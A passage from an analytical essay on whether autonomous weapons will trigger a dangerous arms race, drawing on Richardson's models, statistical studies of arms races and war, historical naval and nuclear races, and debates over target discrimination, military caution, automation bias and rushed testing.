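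Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses a formal model to argue that a greater advantage for attack can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions. This disputes the usual view that such an advantage always makes the world more dangerous. So even if autonomous weapons favour attack, they won't necessarily make everyone worse off.

Nuclear weapons might also make countries react less to a rival's arming. Jervis observed that a country that can still retaliate after a nuclear attack (a second-strike capability) has no purely military reason to match every increase in its rival's nuclear forces. A rival's lead in drones would not remove that protection unless the drones could find and destroy the weapons the country would retaliate with. But countries also arm to defend allies and sea lanes, and to look resolute. Many of the American drones are for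 the Pacific, where the United States still has most of these reasons to arm even though its nuclear weapons deter an attack on the country itself.

### When arming is self-defeating

An arms race can be a rational choice for the countries in it. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, considers a build-up rational if it is the best way for a state to protect its security and other vital interests in its circumstances. He holds that this is true even when the build-up might provoke a war, because the alternatives are worse. A build-up that is badly matched to those circumstances leaves the state less secure and makes war unnecessarily likely.

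Much therefore depends on what the rival wants. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes between greedy states and insecure ones. If China is greedy, the standard answer is to deter it by strengthening US military advantages. But if China is mainly insecure, US drones bought to deter it could frighten it into buying more of its own. American officials cannot tell which kind of state China is by counting its drones, since either kind might buy them.

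Governments often seem to get this wrong. According to a review by Thomas Pankratz for the Austrian defence ministry, Glaser found that nearly all the states in his twentieth-century cases had armed in ways that harmed their own security. Pankratz objected that Glaser's analysis assumes great powers of similar strength and is of little use to small states, middle powers or organisations. This seriously limits how well it applies to autonomous weapons, which many smaller states and armed groups may be able to afford.

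Arming can also make sense for each country separately and still leave both worse off than if both had held back, as in the 1903 memorandum. A build-up can therefore get out of control even when both governments act rationally. To prevent this, each would need a way to be sure that the other was holding back too, which is difficult when the important changes are in software.

### Where Richardson's model falls short

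Richardson's model has no budget ceiling. In the runaway case above, each side's arms would pass 4,400 after fifty years, more than 400 times their starting level. Richardson took infinite growth to mean war, but a critic, Professor Piaggio, replied that bankruptcy would be a more natural reading. Diehl finds neither reading plausible as the model stands, and knows of no state that has gone bankrupt from an arms race. In practice, governments would run short of money or change course long before then, so "without limit" can only mean that the rivalry itself does not stop the build-up. If weapons are cheap, governments can accumulate far more of them before the money runs out.

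Richardson replied to Piaggio, in part, that x stood for "threats minus co-operation" and that military spending was an imperfect measure of it. He used trade to measure cooperation. By that reasoning, two countries with growing arsenals might still avoid a runaway race if their cooperation grew too, but most later users of the model have left cooperation out.

The model also leaves out strategy. Richardson said his equations showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think". His governments respond at a fixed rate to the arms they see today. They never bluff about what they have built or hold back in the hope that a rival will do the same. Other researchers have since derived similar equations by assuming that governments plan ahead, so the pattern doesn't depend on governments failing to think. But a government that plans ahead can change its k, and the worked example assumes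 k stays the same for ten years.

The evidence for the model is also weak. Richardson pointed to military spending before the First World War, which grew roughly as his equations predicted. But Smith explains that the same curve could appear if each country were arming for internal reasons, or if both were responding to a third country. The political scientist Dieter Senghaas rejected the idea of action and reaction, arguing that national armaments policies mainly follow their own priorities. Most surveys of the research find only limited evidence of stable Richardson-type equations in spending or weapons data over time. Researchers also have so much choice over what to measure, and over which years, that they can keep trying versions until one confirms what they already believed.

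This flexibility is useful because the two sides may be building different things. For example, x could be one country's drones and y another's defences against them. But anyone who claims that autonomous weapons will cause a runaway arms race should say what x and y are, and what evidence would show that the claim is wrong.

Software may also break a basic assumption implicit in Richardson's model, that building more arms does not get easier as a country builds more of them. The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued that some new military technologies have increasing returns, so that doubling the effort more than doubles the result. Guidance software is probably one of them, since it costs almost nothing to copy onto the thousandth drone. If so, two rivals might settle at more than one level of arms, and an arms-control agreement might move them from a high level to a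 low one. The weaker side would also have more reason to give up competing in the same technology and turn to something else, such as terrorism.

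## What past arms races show

People worry about arms races mainly because they expect them to end in war. In 1914 Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary, declared that the arms race had made war "inevitable". The peacemakers of 1919 agreed and made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* says the 1930s seemed to prove Grey wrong, because Britain was slow to respond to German rearmament and war came anyway. Since the 1970s, political scientists have tried to settle the question by counting how often arms races end in war.

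### The statistical dispute

Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre later borrowed, started the debate with his 1979 study, *Arms Races and Escalation*. He took 99 serious disputes between major powers and counted how many became all-out wars. To find out whether an arms race had preceded each dispute, he fitted a smooth curve to each country's arms spending and worked out how fast it was growing beforehand. He then multiplied the two rivals' growth rates, so that the result would be high only if both were arming quickly.

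Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars (82%), compared with only three of the other 71 (4%). Wallace concluded that arms races were at the very least an early warning of war and might play a central part in causing it.

Weede (1980), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticized this result in the same journal, and Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to repeat the calculation. The most damaging objection was that most of Wallace's support came from the world wars, which he had split into pairs of states. In 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary fought Britain, France and Russia. That makes six pairs, but all six went to war within a fortnight over the same crisis, so counting them separately turns one piece of evidence into six. Wallace even included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was nearly over.

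The critics also objected to how he had identified arms races. He never published his index, and others could not reproduce it. The index multiplied the two sides' growth rates, so growth of 25% on one side and 4% on the other scored the same as 10% on each, and a one-sided build-up could count as a race.

Diehl changed the coding and the index, and examined 86 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. Three of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, compared with ten of the other 74. He found no real relationship, even after allowing for one-sided build-ups or differences between the two centuries. With so few cases, a gap of this size would appear by chance roughly one time in three. But 12 build-ups are too few to show that arms races make no difference.

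In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried to resolve the argument by testing different measures of an arms race on different sets of disputes. One test applied Diehl's measure to all militarised disputes between major powers, not only the serious ones.

| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
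| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl and Sample both found that about one in four disputes became a war when there had been an arms race. They disagree mostly about how often disputes become wars without an arms race. Sample's lower figure may partly reflect the milder disputes she included, but her sample is three times as large, and chance would produce a gap as large as hers between disputes with and without an arms race only about three times in 10,000. She found a significant link between arms races and war whichever measure or set of disputes she used, and removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference.

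Sample also noticed that many of the arms races that Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that went to war within five years. The correction is reasonable, because an arms race need not lead to war in the next crisis. But it may also bring the world wars back into the count. For example, the German march into the Rhineland in 1936 ended without a shot, but Germany was at war with France three years later.

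Wallace's 82% is therefore far too high. Disputes that follow an arms race are probably two or three times as likely as usual to become wars. Even in Sample's figures, nearly three-quarters of these disputes did not become wars.

*The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) extended the analysis to smaller states. It found that mutual build-ups made war more likely in disputes between two major states or two minor ones, but not between a major state and a minor one. After the Second World War, the pattern disappeared among major states and changed substantially for the others. This is reassuring about the United States and China, though there have been few major powers since 1945 and the Cold War accounts for much of their history.

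### Whether arming causes the wars

States that expect a war buy weapons for it. If two countries claim the same province, the quarrel could cause both the arms race and the war, and cancelling the arms orders might only change who wins. Crescenzi and Diehl replied to Sample along these lines in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998). They wanted researchers to find out whether arms races lead to war directly, lead to it indirectly, or merely accompany it.

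Some evidence suggests that arms races start in places that were already dangerous. According to *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races*, they are most likely when rivals compete over something that matters a great deal to them. Territory is one example, and Sample found that territorial disputes were much more likely than others to become wars under nearly all circumstances.

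Another weakness of the early studies was that they started from disputes, so they could only show what happened once deterrence had already failed. They would have missed any arms race that frightened two rivals into leaving each other alone. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), Gibler, Rider and Hutchison therefore identified arms races without looking at whether a dispute followed. They studied pairs of states that regarded each other as rivals between 1816 and 1993, and found that those in arms races had more disputes and more wars. The link remained when they used a statistical model to allow for the possibility that hostility was causing both the arming and the fighting, and they found no sign of deterrence.

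This is the best evidence that arms races themselves add to the danger, because it compares rivals with other rivals, not with countries like Belgium and Portugal that have nothing to fight about. But some rivals hate each other more than others do, and a statistical model can only adjust for hostility that researchers have measured. Motives distinguish an arms race from two countries that happen to be buying weapons at the same time, and Nioutsikos argues that research on Greece and Turkey has reached a stalemate because motives are so hard to capture.

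Arming could also change how leaders behave in a crisis. In *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik*, Sample (1998) argued that governments live in a culture that treats force as the normal way to deal with rivals. When both sides are arming, she argued, that culture affects how they interpret each other's moves and which responses they consider, so a dispute they might have settled is more likely to end in war. If she is right, a state's beliefs about an arms race matter as well as its weapons.

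*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro 2025), the newest large study, is more reassuring. It compared military spending and armed conflict in 161 countries over 75 years and found that spending more did not make conflict more likely in the short run. Countries tend to arm when they expect a war, which should make military spending look more dangerous than it is, so finding no increase in conflict is fairly strong evidence against a short-run effect.

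In the long run, conflict became slightly less likely. A 12% rise in spending went with a 2% fall in the chance of conflict ten years later. Countries in the data were in conflict in 26% of years on average, so a 2% fall would bring that to about 25.5%. Most of the effect came from civil wars. The same rise in spending went with a 3.6% fall in the risk for democracies but a 0.84% increase for autocracies.

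Benmelech and Monteiro found that the joint military spending of a pair of countries had no significant effect on direct fighting between them. When they also counted indirect conflict, such as one country backing the other's enemies, an 11% rise in joint spending reduced the risk of conflict by 5.3% after ten years. But they had only 61 conflicts, and because they added the two countries' spending together, they could not separate an arms race from a build-up by one side. Their results count against the idea that military spending in general provokes war, but are much weaker evidence about rivals arming against each other.

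Higher spending also made the wars that did happen deadlier. The same 12% rise went with 1.8% more battle deaths a year, although the country that spent more lost fewer of its own people. Deterrence through spending therefore seems a rather poor bargain, even if arms races cause few wars.

### How earlier races ended

Averages cannot show how a particular race started or why it stopped. The political scientist Samuel Huntington tried to explain both in *Arms Races* (1958), which listed 13 races since 1840, most of them between European powers. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the article in 1987, its editors added how each race had ended. Five had ended in war after an average of about five years, three in arms control after about ten, and four had petered out after about 20. The nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union was still going on.

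Huntington believed that races were most dangerous at the start, before the rivals had got used to each other's behaviour. The figures seem to support him, but they are weak evidence. A race that leads to war is short because the war ends it. All five of those races also came just before one of the two world wars, so this small sample has the same problem as Wallace's larger one.

Huntington identified two dangerous moments in an arms race. The first comes when a state sees a rival beginning to catch up and may be tempted to attack while it is still ahead. The second comes if the state does nothing for years, then realises it has fallen behind and frantically tries to recover. The rival may then fight before it loses what it has gained. Huntington thought France and Britain made the mistake of waiting too long to respond to Germany in the 1930s. He considered it safer to build more arms at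 once to keep or restore the old balance, and usually better still to find allies.

### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898. Its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, at first wanted a fleet smaller than the Royal Navy but strong enough that Britain could not fight it without serious losses, which would leave Britain at the mercy of France and Russia. Instead, the German fleet drove Britain towards France and Russia. Tirpitz also knew that Germany would have to pass through a "danger zone" in which Britain might destroy the fleet before it was ready. The British government never seriously considered such an attack, but some senior people talked about it enough to cause repeated scares in Germany.

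New technology then gave Germany another chance to match the Royal Navy. In 1904 Admiral John Fisher proposed a battleship armed entirely with big guns, later called the Dreadnought, which would make every existing battleship obsolete. Many British people were horrified, because most of those battleships were British. In 1908 Britain had 63 of the older battleships to Germany's 26, but it had authorised only 12 Dreadnoughts to Germany's nine.

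Huntington still thought Fisher was right. The United States had authorised two ships like the Dreadnought in 1905, and Germany was moving in the same direction, so another country would soon have built one if Britain had not. Starting early kept Britain ahead. Germany came closest in 1911, when its fleet of Dreadnoughts and similar ships reached 64% of British strength.

Each side could count the other's ships but still made mistakes. In 1909 the British government wrongly suspected that Germany was secretly building faster than it had announced, so it authorised four extra Dreadnoughts.

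This race also shows that budgets can be a poor guide to whether an arms race is under way. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives it as a classic example of countries locked in spiralling defence spending. British naval spending rose over the whole period, but it fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, even as the Dreadnought intensified the competition. Huntington explained that a race in new weapons mostly moves money from old weapons to new ones, and becomes much more expensive only when a country tries to keep both. The Pentagon's 2027 request, which would raise the whole defence budget by 44%, looks like an attempt to keep both.

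The naval race slackened after 1912, without a treaty. Britain had proposed several agreements, but the Germans saw these as attempts to stop the competition when Britain was furthest ahead. Tirpitz eventually accepted a ratio of 16 British capital ships to 10 German ones, because Britain had shown that it could and would outbuild him. Germany also needed the money for its army, which it had neglected while it built the fleet.

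By 1914, the naval race was no longer the most dangerous one. Germany was competing on land with France and Russia, and each side was badly wrong about the other. The Germans thought the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French thought the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. Grey's claim that arms had made the war inevitable fits this late race on land better than the naval race between Britain and Germany. But the naval race did contribute to the war by pushing Britain to side with Germany's enemies.

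### The Washington Treaty

A treaty stopped the next naval race. Near the end of the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were starting or planning large building programmes. In Washington in 1922, they agreed to limit their battleships, with the American, British and Japanese fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted lower limits.

The Washington Treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships, so Britain and the United States competed in those instead. A second agreement, the London Treaty of 1930, settled that rivalry. The Washington Treaty shows that states can cap an arms race before it gets far, but also that they may shift it to weapons the treaty does not limit.

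Huntington thought cost had been the most powerful motive for limiting arms before nuclear weapons, as long as both sides felt the burden about equally. He gave the example of Argentina and Chile, which spent the 1890s arming over disputed borders. By 1901 Chile's president was saying that his country must either use its weapons or reduce them. The next year the two countries limited their navies and agreed to arbitrate their remaining border disputes. A country that can easily afford an arms race has less reason to stop. When Russia proposed a five-year freeze on military budgets in 1899, Germany refused, and one of its delegates boasted that the German people were getting richer every year.

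The Washington system lasted until 1934, when Japan decided that it would no longer accept a smaller fleet. The 5:5:3 ratio had not changed, but Japan had new leaders, who found permanent inferiority incompatible with their ambitions. Huntington suggests that Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because it wanted to act before a huge American shipbuilding programme ended Japanese naval superiority in the western Pacific.

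A treaty that holds for 12 years is still valuable, and this one probably saved all three countries a great deal of money. But such agreements are rare, and most states can usually arm as much as they like. Coe and Dalton (2023) find that serious international efforts to limit arming as a whole have occurred only twice: among the major powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers at the start of the Cold War.

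### The US-Soviet nuclear race

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first hydrogen weapon ten months after the United States did, and by 1957 the two countries were level in developing long-range missiles. Huntington thought it was typical for rivals to catch up this quickly, because scientists working on the same problem in different countries tend to reach the same answer at about the same time.

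This race had false scares too. In 1956, exaggerated reports of Soviet aircraft production helped persuade Congress to give the US Air Force an extra $900 million.

One of the most dangerous changes was putting several separately aimed warheads on each missile, which the United States began to do in 1970. Suppose that each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos and that an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead on each missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 silos and has no missiles left, while the victim still has 500. With ten warheads on each missile, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and still have 800.

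The numbers are invented, but the effect was real. A first strike became more attractive without either side needing more missiles, and each side had more reason to fear one. Missiles on submarines reduced the danger because an attacker could not find them all.

The Soviet Union soon had such missiles as well, which left America's land-based missiles vulnerable. The editors of the 1987 reprint of Huntington's article argued that Britain's old naval rule would have prevented this. In the nineteenth century the Royal Navy tried never to be first with an invention that made its own ships obsolete, and instead prepared to outbuild any rival that introduced one. But Fisher broke this rule, and was probably right. A leading power has to guess whether its rivals would develop a weapon even if it held back, and it may find out only after building the weapon itself.

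The first agreements did not stop the arms race. In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union could keep adding warheads to the missiles they already had. START, a treaty signed in 1991, reduced both. By then the Soviet Union was about to collapse, and its collapse did more than any treaty to end the race. The last of the treaties that followed, New START, expired in February 2026.

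During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union spent over 40 years building far more weapons than they could have used, but they never fought each other directly. This is evidence against the view that arms races always end in war. It offers less reassurance that arms races can be controlled, because the most useful limits came near the end, after decades of build-up.

### What carries over to autonomous weapons

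Governments could count battleships in a shipyard and missile silos from space. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* points out that AI systems are much harder to count. On balance, this supports the warnings of a race. The treaties of 1922 and 1972 limited things each side could see, and even then the parties kept competing in whatever the treaties left out. Extra warheads made a missile far more dangerous without changing the number of launchers, and new software could do the same for drones without changing their number.

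Critics could cite Huntington, who thought an arms race requires information about the rival's weapons. However, the British in 1909 and the Americans in 1956 responded to what they feared and did not need accurate information to do so.

Secrecy may also remove one way for a race to end. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* treats arms races as a way for rivals to reveal information to each other. Britain's shipbuilding showed Tirpitz that he could not win, and he gave up. A government with better targeting software could not easily prove its advantage to a rival without showing the rival how to copy or defeat the software.

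Few countries could build Dreadnoughts or nuclear missiles. The Washington treaty needed only five powers to limit the world's battleships, and the nuclear treaties needed only two. If many more states can build autonomous weapons, more of them would have to agree to any limits, which again supports the warning of an uncontrollable race. The peace among the major powers since 1945 would also be less relevant, because it involves only a handful of countries, most of which have nuclear weapons and strong reasons to avoid fighting each other. Two smaller states with cheap drones and a border dispute would have fewer such reasons.

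The critics' best historical argument rests on nuclear weapons, which the great powers still have. If those weapons are the reason build-ups among major states stopped leading to war, a drone race between the United States and China might not lead to war either, unless the drones threatened the nuclear weapons.

The effect of the technology's speed is harder to judge. A battleship took years to build, so a government had time to notice a rival's programme and respond or negotiate. Drones and their software can change in weeks, which seems to support the warning of an uncontrollable race, but Huntington's argument supports the critics. He compared a race in numbers to a marathon, in which a country that falls behind may never catch up and may decide to fight instead. A race in technology is more like a series of sprints, each with a new start. No lead lasts, so the rivals stay roughly equal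 and neither has much to gain from war. He even thought such a race might be a desirable way for the superpowers to compete.

Huntington's argument has two problems when applied to autonomous weapons. He assumed that a new weapon takes years to go from design to large-scale use, which gives the other side time to catch up before the inventor can exploit the lead. An army that can update thousands of drones overnight might be able to exploit its lead at once, even if the lead lasts only a month. He also said that arms races are most dangerous when they begin, and that races in fast-changing technology are "always beginning, never ending". If both statements are true, a race in military software could keep returning to its most dangerous stage.

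## Whether technical limits and military caution will slow adoption

Armies won't race to adopt autonomous weapons unless they trust the software enough to use it. Ganascia and colleagues thought the weapons described in the 2015 letter were much further away than the "years, not decades" its signatories predicted, because nobody knew how to make a machine recognise a lawful human target. Other critics expect the armed forces to hold back because commanders don't want a weapon that might hit their own side. If either group is right, governments have more time to agree on limits than the signatories expected.

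### Telling fighters from civilians

The letter's example was a small armed drone that searches for and kills people who meet "pre-defined criteria". Ganascia and colleagues asked what those criteria could be. Detecting a moving target takes no AI, but finding a man who resembles a sketch and is trying to hide is far harder. If the fighters wear no uniform, a camera may show nothing that distinguishes them from civilians.

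Ganascia and colleagues wrote that an autonomous weapon would need a mathematical description of the situations it might meet and of everything in them that matters, although no battlefield is standard. It would have to recognise those situations from its sensors and then work out whether an attack was lawful, which means sparing civilians, using no more force than the aim justifies and causing no needless suffering. Lawyers and officers apply these principles by judgement, and Ganascia and colleagues saw no obvious way to turn them into objective criteria.

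Machine learning may not get round this, because although a program can learn from examples without a written rule, somebody usually has to label the examples. If people can't tell child soldiers from children playing at war in photographs, they can't label the photographs correctly, and a program trained on those labels won't learn to distinguish them either. For criteria such as membership of a particular group, Ganascia and colleagues thought it would be "impossible to build a training set". They expected such problems to delay the weapons, "perhaps indefinitely".

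The point about labels still holds. AI has improved enormously since 2018, but no program can extract information that a picture doesn't contain. However, soldiers face the same uncertainty and are often tired or frightened, so an army might accept a machine that makes as many mistakes as its own troops.

An army can also avoid much of the problem by choosing easier targets. Ganascia and colleagues noted that weapons already recognise tanks, radars and missile batteries by comparing sensor signals with a stored library. The software could not detect nearby civilians, but a commander can partly deal with that by sending the weapon to the most heavily fought stretches of a front line, where few civilians remain.

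Some users won't care whether a weapon can tell civilians from combatants. Ganascia and colleagues made this point themselves when they disputed the letter's claim that autonomous weapons are ideal for assassination and ethnic killing. They wrote that people who fight dirty wars may have little interest in precision. This weakens their own claim as well as the letter's, because a warlord who doesn't mind killing civilians has no reason to wait until a machine can recognise them.

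### What armies had fielded by late 2026

Most of the AI in the attack drones over Ukraine steers the drone to a target but doesn't choose the target. A pilot selects a vehicle on the drone's video, and the software steers the last stretch, where jamming or the terrain often cuts the radio link. The Pentagon would call this semi-autonomous, because a person chose that particular vehicle.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that drones with this final guidance succeed around 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for drones that a pilot has to fly all the way (*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, 2025). At the middle of each range, an army needs an average of nearly seven piloted drones for each hit, but only about 1.3 guided ones. This gives armies a strong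 reason to let software do more of the work.

Several weapons already go further and select the particular target themselves.

| What the software does | Who picks the particular target | Example | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers a drone over its last stretch | The pilot | Many Ukrainian attack drones | Widely, in the current war |
| Fires at incoming missiles or aircraft | The software, while a crew can stop it | The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System and the Army's Patriot | Since the 1980s |
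| Circles until it detects a radar, then dives at it | The software | Israel's Harpy | Since the 1990s |
| Searches for targets on the ground | The software, reportedly | Russia's V2U | Since 2025 |

The last row is the closest to what the signatories feared, and the evidence for it is the weakest. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, described the weapons in use in Ukraine as "partially autonomous" in February 2026. In November Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy said that AI-enhanced drones can now select and attack a target that nobody chose beforehand, according to Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026). Arbel and Tokson say that Russia and Ukraine have both deployed drones that do this. All of them may be right, since one drone can have several modes. Its wreckage may not show which mode was on, and nobody outside the two armies knows how often a machine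 has chosen the target.

Ukraine also has plenty of training data for some kinds of target. By the end of 2024, a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected 2 million hours of drone video, according to its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev. Such footage can train a program to recognise a tank under camouflage netting, but it can't do much to help a program distinguish a fighter in civilian clothes from a civilian.

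"Perhaps indefinitely" was therefore too pessimistic about machines that hunt for military equipment, and the signatories were roughly right about the timing. The technical objection still holds for attacks on individual people among civilians, because no army has publicly shown a machine that can reliably tell who is a fighter. This limits how armies can lawfully use autonomous weapons, but it does little to stop them from racing to build such weapons for use against each other's vehicles, ships and drones.

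### Range and firepower

Ganascia and colleagues also objected to calling autonomous weapons the third revolution in warfare. Gunpowder and nuclear bombs increased firepower, but a drone that picks its own target carries the same explosive as one flown by a pilot. They saw autonomy as another step in a progression from the bow to the musket, the bomber and the remotely piloted drone, each of which moved soldiers farther from their targets.

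This is correct for a single drone but misleading for a whole army. Suppose an army has 100 pilots who can each fly one drone at a time, so it can attack with 100 drones at once. If each pilot could instead launch 20 drones that choose their own targets, the army could attack with 2,000. These numbers are made up, and the army would still have to build and transport the drones, but its firepower would no longer depend on how many pilots it had trained.

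Autonomy is most useful when the link to the operator fails, which can happen at 10 km as easily as at 3,000. Greater range is a smaller gain, because operators already control drones from more than 3,000 km away, as Ganascia and colleagues mention. Either advantage gives a rival reason to respond, whether or not it is a revolution.

### What militaries want from their weapons

Other critics argue that armed forces have their own reasons for caution. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that predictions of reckless adoption overlook the basic fact that "militaries want their systems to work". Modern forces test their equipment strictly, and he considers the difficulty of fully validating AI a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Militaries also like to have full control of their weapons, so they have reason not to hand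 decisions to machines and to train operators not to trust machines blindly.

He was writing mainly about nuclear forces, where caution is probably strongest because an error in a warning system could destroy a country. Crashing a cheap drone is a small loss. An army that expects to lose thousands of drones anyway can risk sending some that it has barely tested, as long as they don't endanger its own troops. An army's desire for reliable weapons is therefore a weaker restraint on the inexpensive weapons at the centre of the 2015 warning.

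Ganascia and colleagues believed that the Pentagon had already been unusually cautious. They wrote that in 2012 it had imposed a ten-year moratorium on both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and concluded that "there is a ban". This is a mistake, because the directive they cited, 3000.09, set up a process for approving autonomous weapons, and most semi-autonomous weapons didn't need that approval.

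The ten years probably come from a clause under which the 2012 directive would have expired in November 2022 unless the Pentagon renewed it. Human Rights Watch had similarly called the directive a moratorium in effect in 2013, because lethal systems needed a waiver from senior officials. But those officials could grant the waiver. The Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023 and kept the approval process.

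The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the directive requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person must assess the surroundings, decide to use the weapon and judge that its use will be lawful, but the weapon may then operate without a person approving each attack. France is stricter and maintains that a human must stay in the decision-making loop.

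Congress has added some oversight. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons for it. Until the end of 2029 he must also report each year on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. But as of April, Congress had not written the directive's requirements into law, so the Pentagon could loosen them without a vote. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would go much further, with dozens of pages of rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, according to Horowitz and Kahn's October article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

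### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Military caution also changes over time. Horowitz divides the adoption of a new technology into three stages, according to how people's trust in it compares with how well it works.

At first, people are too enthusiastic about a new technology and show automation bias, trusting a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Disappointment or accidents then lead them to trust the technology too little, even as it improves. In the American Civil War, for example, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating ones. The newer rifles were already mature, and the delay in adopting them probably hurt the Union army. Eventually experience brings trust into line with performance, which Horowitz calls calibration.

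In an experiment on automation bias by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants who did a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid performed worse than those who had no aid. They missed events that the computer failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and other, entirely accurate information.

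Horowitz's military example is the Patriot, an American air-defence missile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In the British case, the software had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to accept that classification. Automation bias was one cause, but British investigators thought that the transmitter that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably also failed.

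The Patriot case is also a reason to doubt the three stages, because years of service don't produce calibration if crews get little experience of the situation that matters. By 2003 the US Army had operated the system for nearly two decades, and its crews should have known when to distrust it. But they had rarely used it in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

Most armies have little chance to learn about autonomous weapons in peacetime, which is a serious problem for these weapons. An army at war can learn much faster. If its drones attack the wrong vehicles, somebody may correct the software within days. However, operators who have come to trust the old version may be wrong to trust the new one.

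Horowitz describes his model as notional, and not every technology goes through a period of hype. If he is right, though, militaries will be least cautious when the technology is least reliable. He thinks the danger is greatest when there is enough enthusiasm to deploy a system but researchers have not yet solved its safety problems. After an accident, a military may overreact and turn against the technology as a whole, which would slow adoption only after the harm had occurred.

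Horowitz and Kahn found that people with little knowledge and experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it, so training should help. Even so, involving a person in the decision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Horowitz and Kahn report that US Central Command used Maven, an AI system that recommends targets, in this year's American campaign against Iran. Maven's users can reject its recommendations, but participants in Skitka's experiment relied too much on the computer even though they were free to ignore it.

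### Prediction and judgement

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, give another reason to doubt that militaries will quickly hand over to machines. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they describe AI as a way to make predictions more easily. Predictions are useful only when they are based on good data and combined with judgement, by which they mean deciding what matters and how much. They argue that as prediction gets easier, data and judgement become more valuable, so AI makes people more important in war.

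Suppose a program estimates an 80% chance that a vehicle is an enemy truck and a 20% chance that it is an ambulance. If nothing else matters, attacking makes sense only if hitting an ambulance would be less than four times as bad as hitting the truck would be good. A better program might estimate a 95% chance that it is a truck, which would raise that limit to 19 times. But no improvement in the program can establish how bad it is to hit an ambulance, so somebody has to decide that.

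Goldfarb and Lindsay add that good data and clear judgement are often missing in war. The enemy hides, feeds sensors false information and attacks the data itself. They therefore expect armies that adopt AI to become more complicated organisations, and its use in war to bring friction and controversy more than rapid robotic victories.

The Pentagon's difficulties with its drone programme are consistent with this argument. However, a person can exercise judgement long before the weapon fires. A commander can decide in the morning that 95% is good enough and send out a thousand drones with that setting. Human judgement then matters more, as Goldfarb and Lindsay predict, because one decision governs a thousand attacks. But if the commander was wrong, nobody will be there to notice. Their argument shows that armies will still need people and gives some reason to expect slower adoption, but it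 doesn't show that people will control each attack.

### How rivalry can cut testing short

Scharre agrees that militaries want weapons they can trust and control, but he doubts this will be enough to prevent the rushed testing he fears. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* calls this rush a "race to the bottom" on safety.

Armed forces tolerate more accidents than most organisations. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly 32% of all deaths in the services. Scharre describes this as business as usual. Military leaders regard deaths in training and in tests of new equipment as tragic but unavoidable.

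He also argues that slow bureaucracies are not always careful. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment, but the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight. The Pentagon's chief weapons buyer later called this "acquisition malpractice". The V-22 Osprey's managers likewise put meeting a funding deadline ahead of finishing its tests.

These cases show that militaries cut testing short, but not that rivalry is the reason, since neither aircraft was being rushed into service ahead of a foreign one. Scharre's evidence on competition comes from companies. He says the rush to beat others to market may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airline autopilots. Fear of China could plausibly have a similar effect on the Pentagon, and wartime would probably make it worse, but there is little direct evidence.

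AI makes inadequate testing more dangerous, because machine learning can fail in unfamiliar ways. A 2019 RAND Corporation study ordered by Congress found the Pentagon's testing methods "nowhere close to ensuring" that AI applications would perform safely. A US national commission on AI later warned that Russia and China were likely to test their systems even less.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a mathematical model to show how a race can make even careful competitors take risks. In the model, teams compete to build a single, immensely powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will work without causing a disaster. More skilled teams progress faster, but choosing more safety slows a team down. The team that makes the most progress wins.

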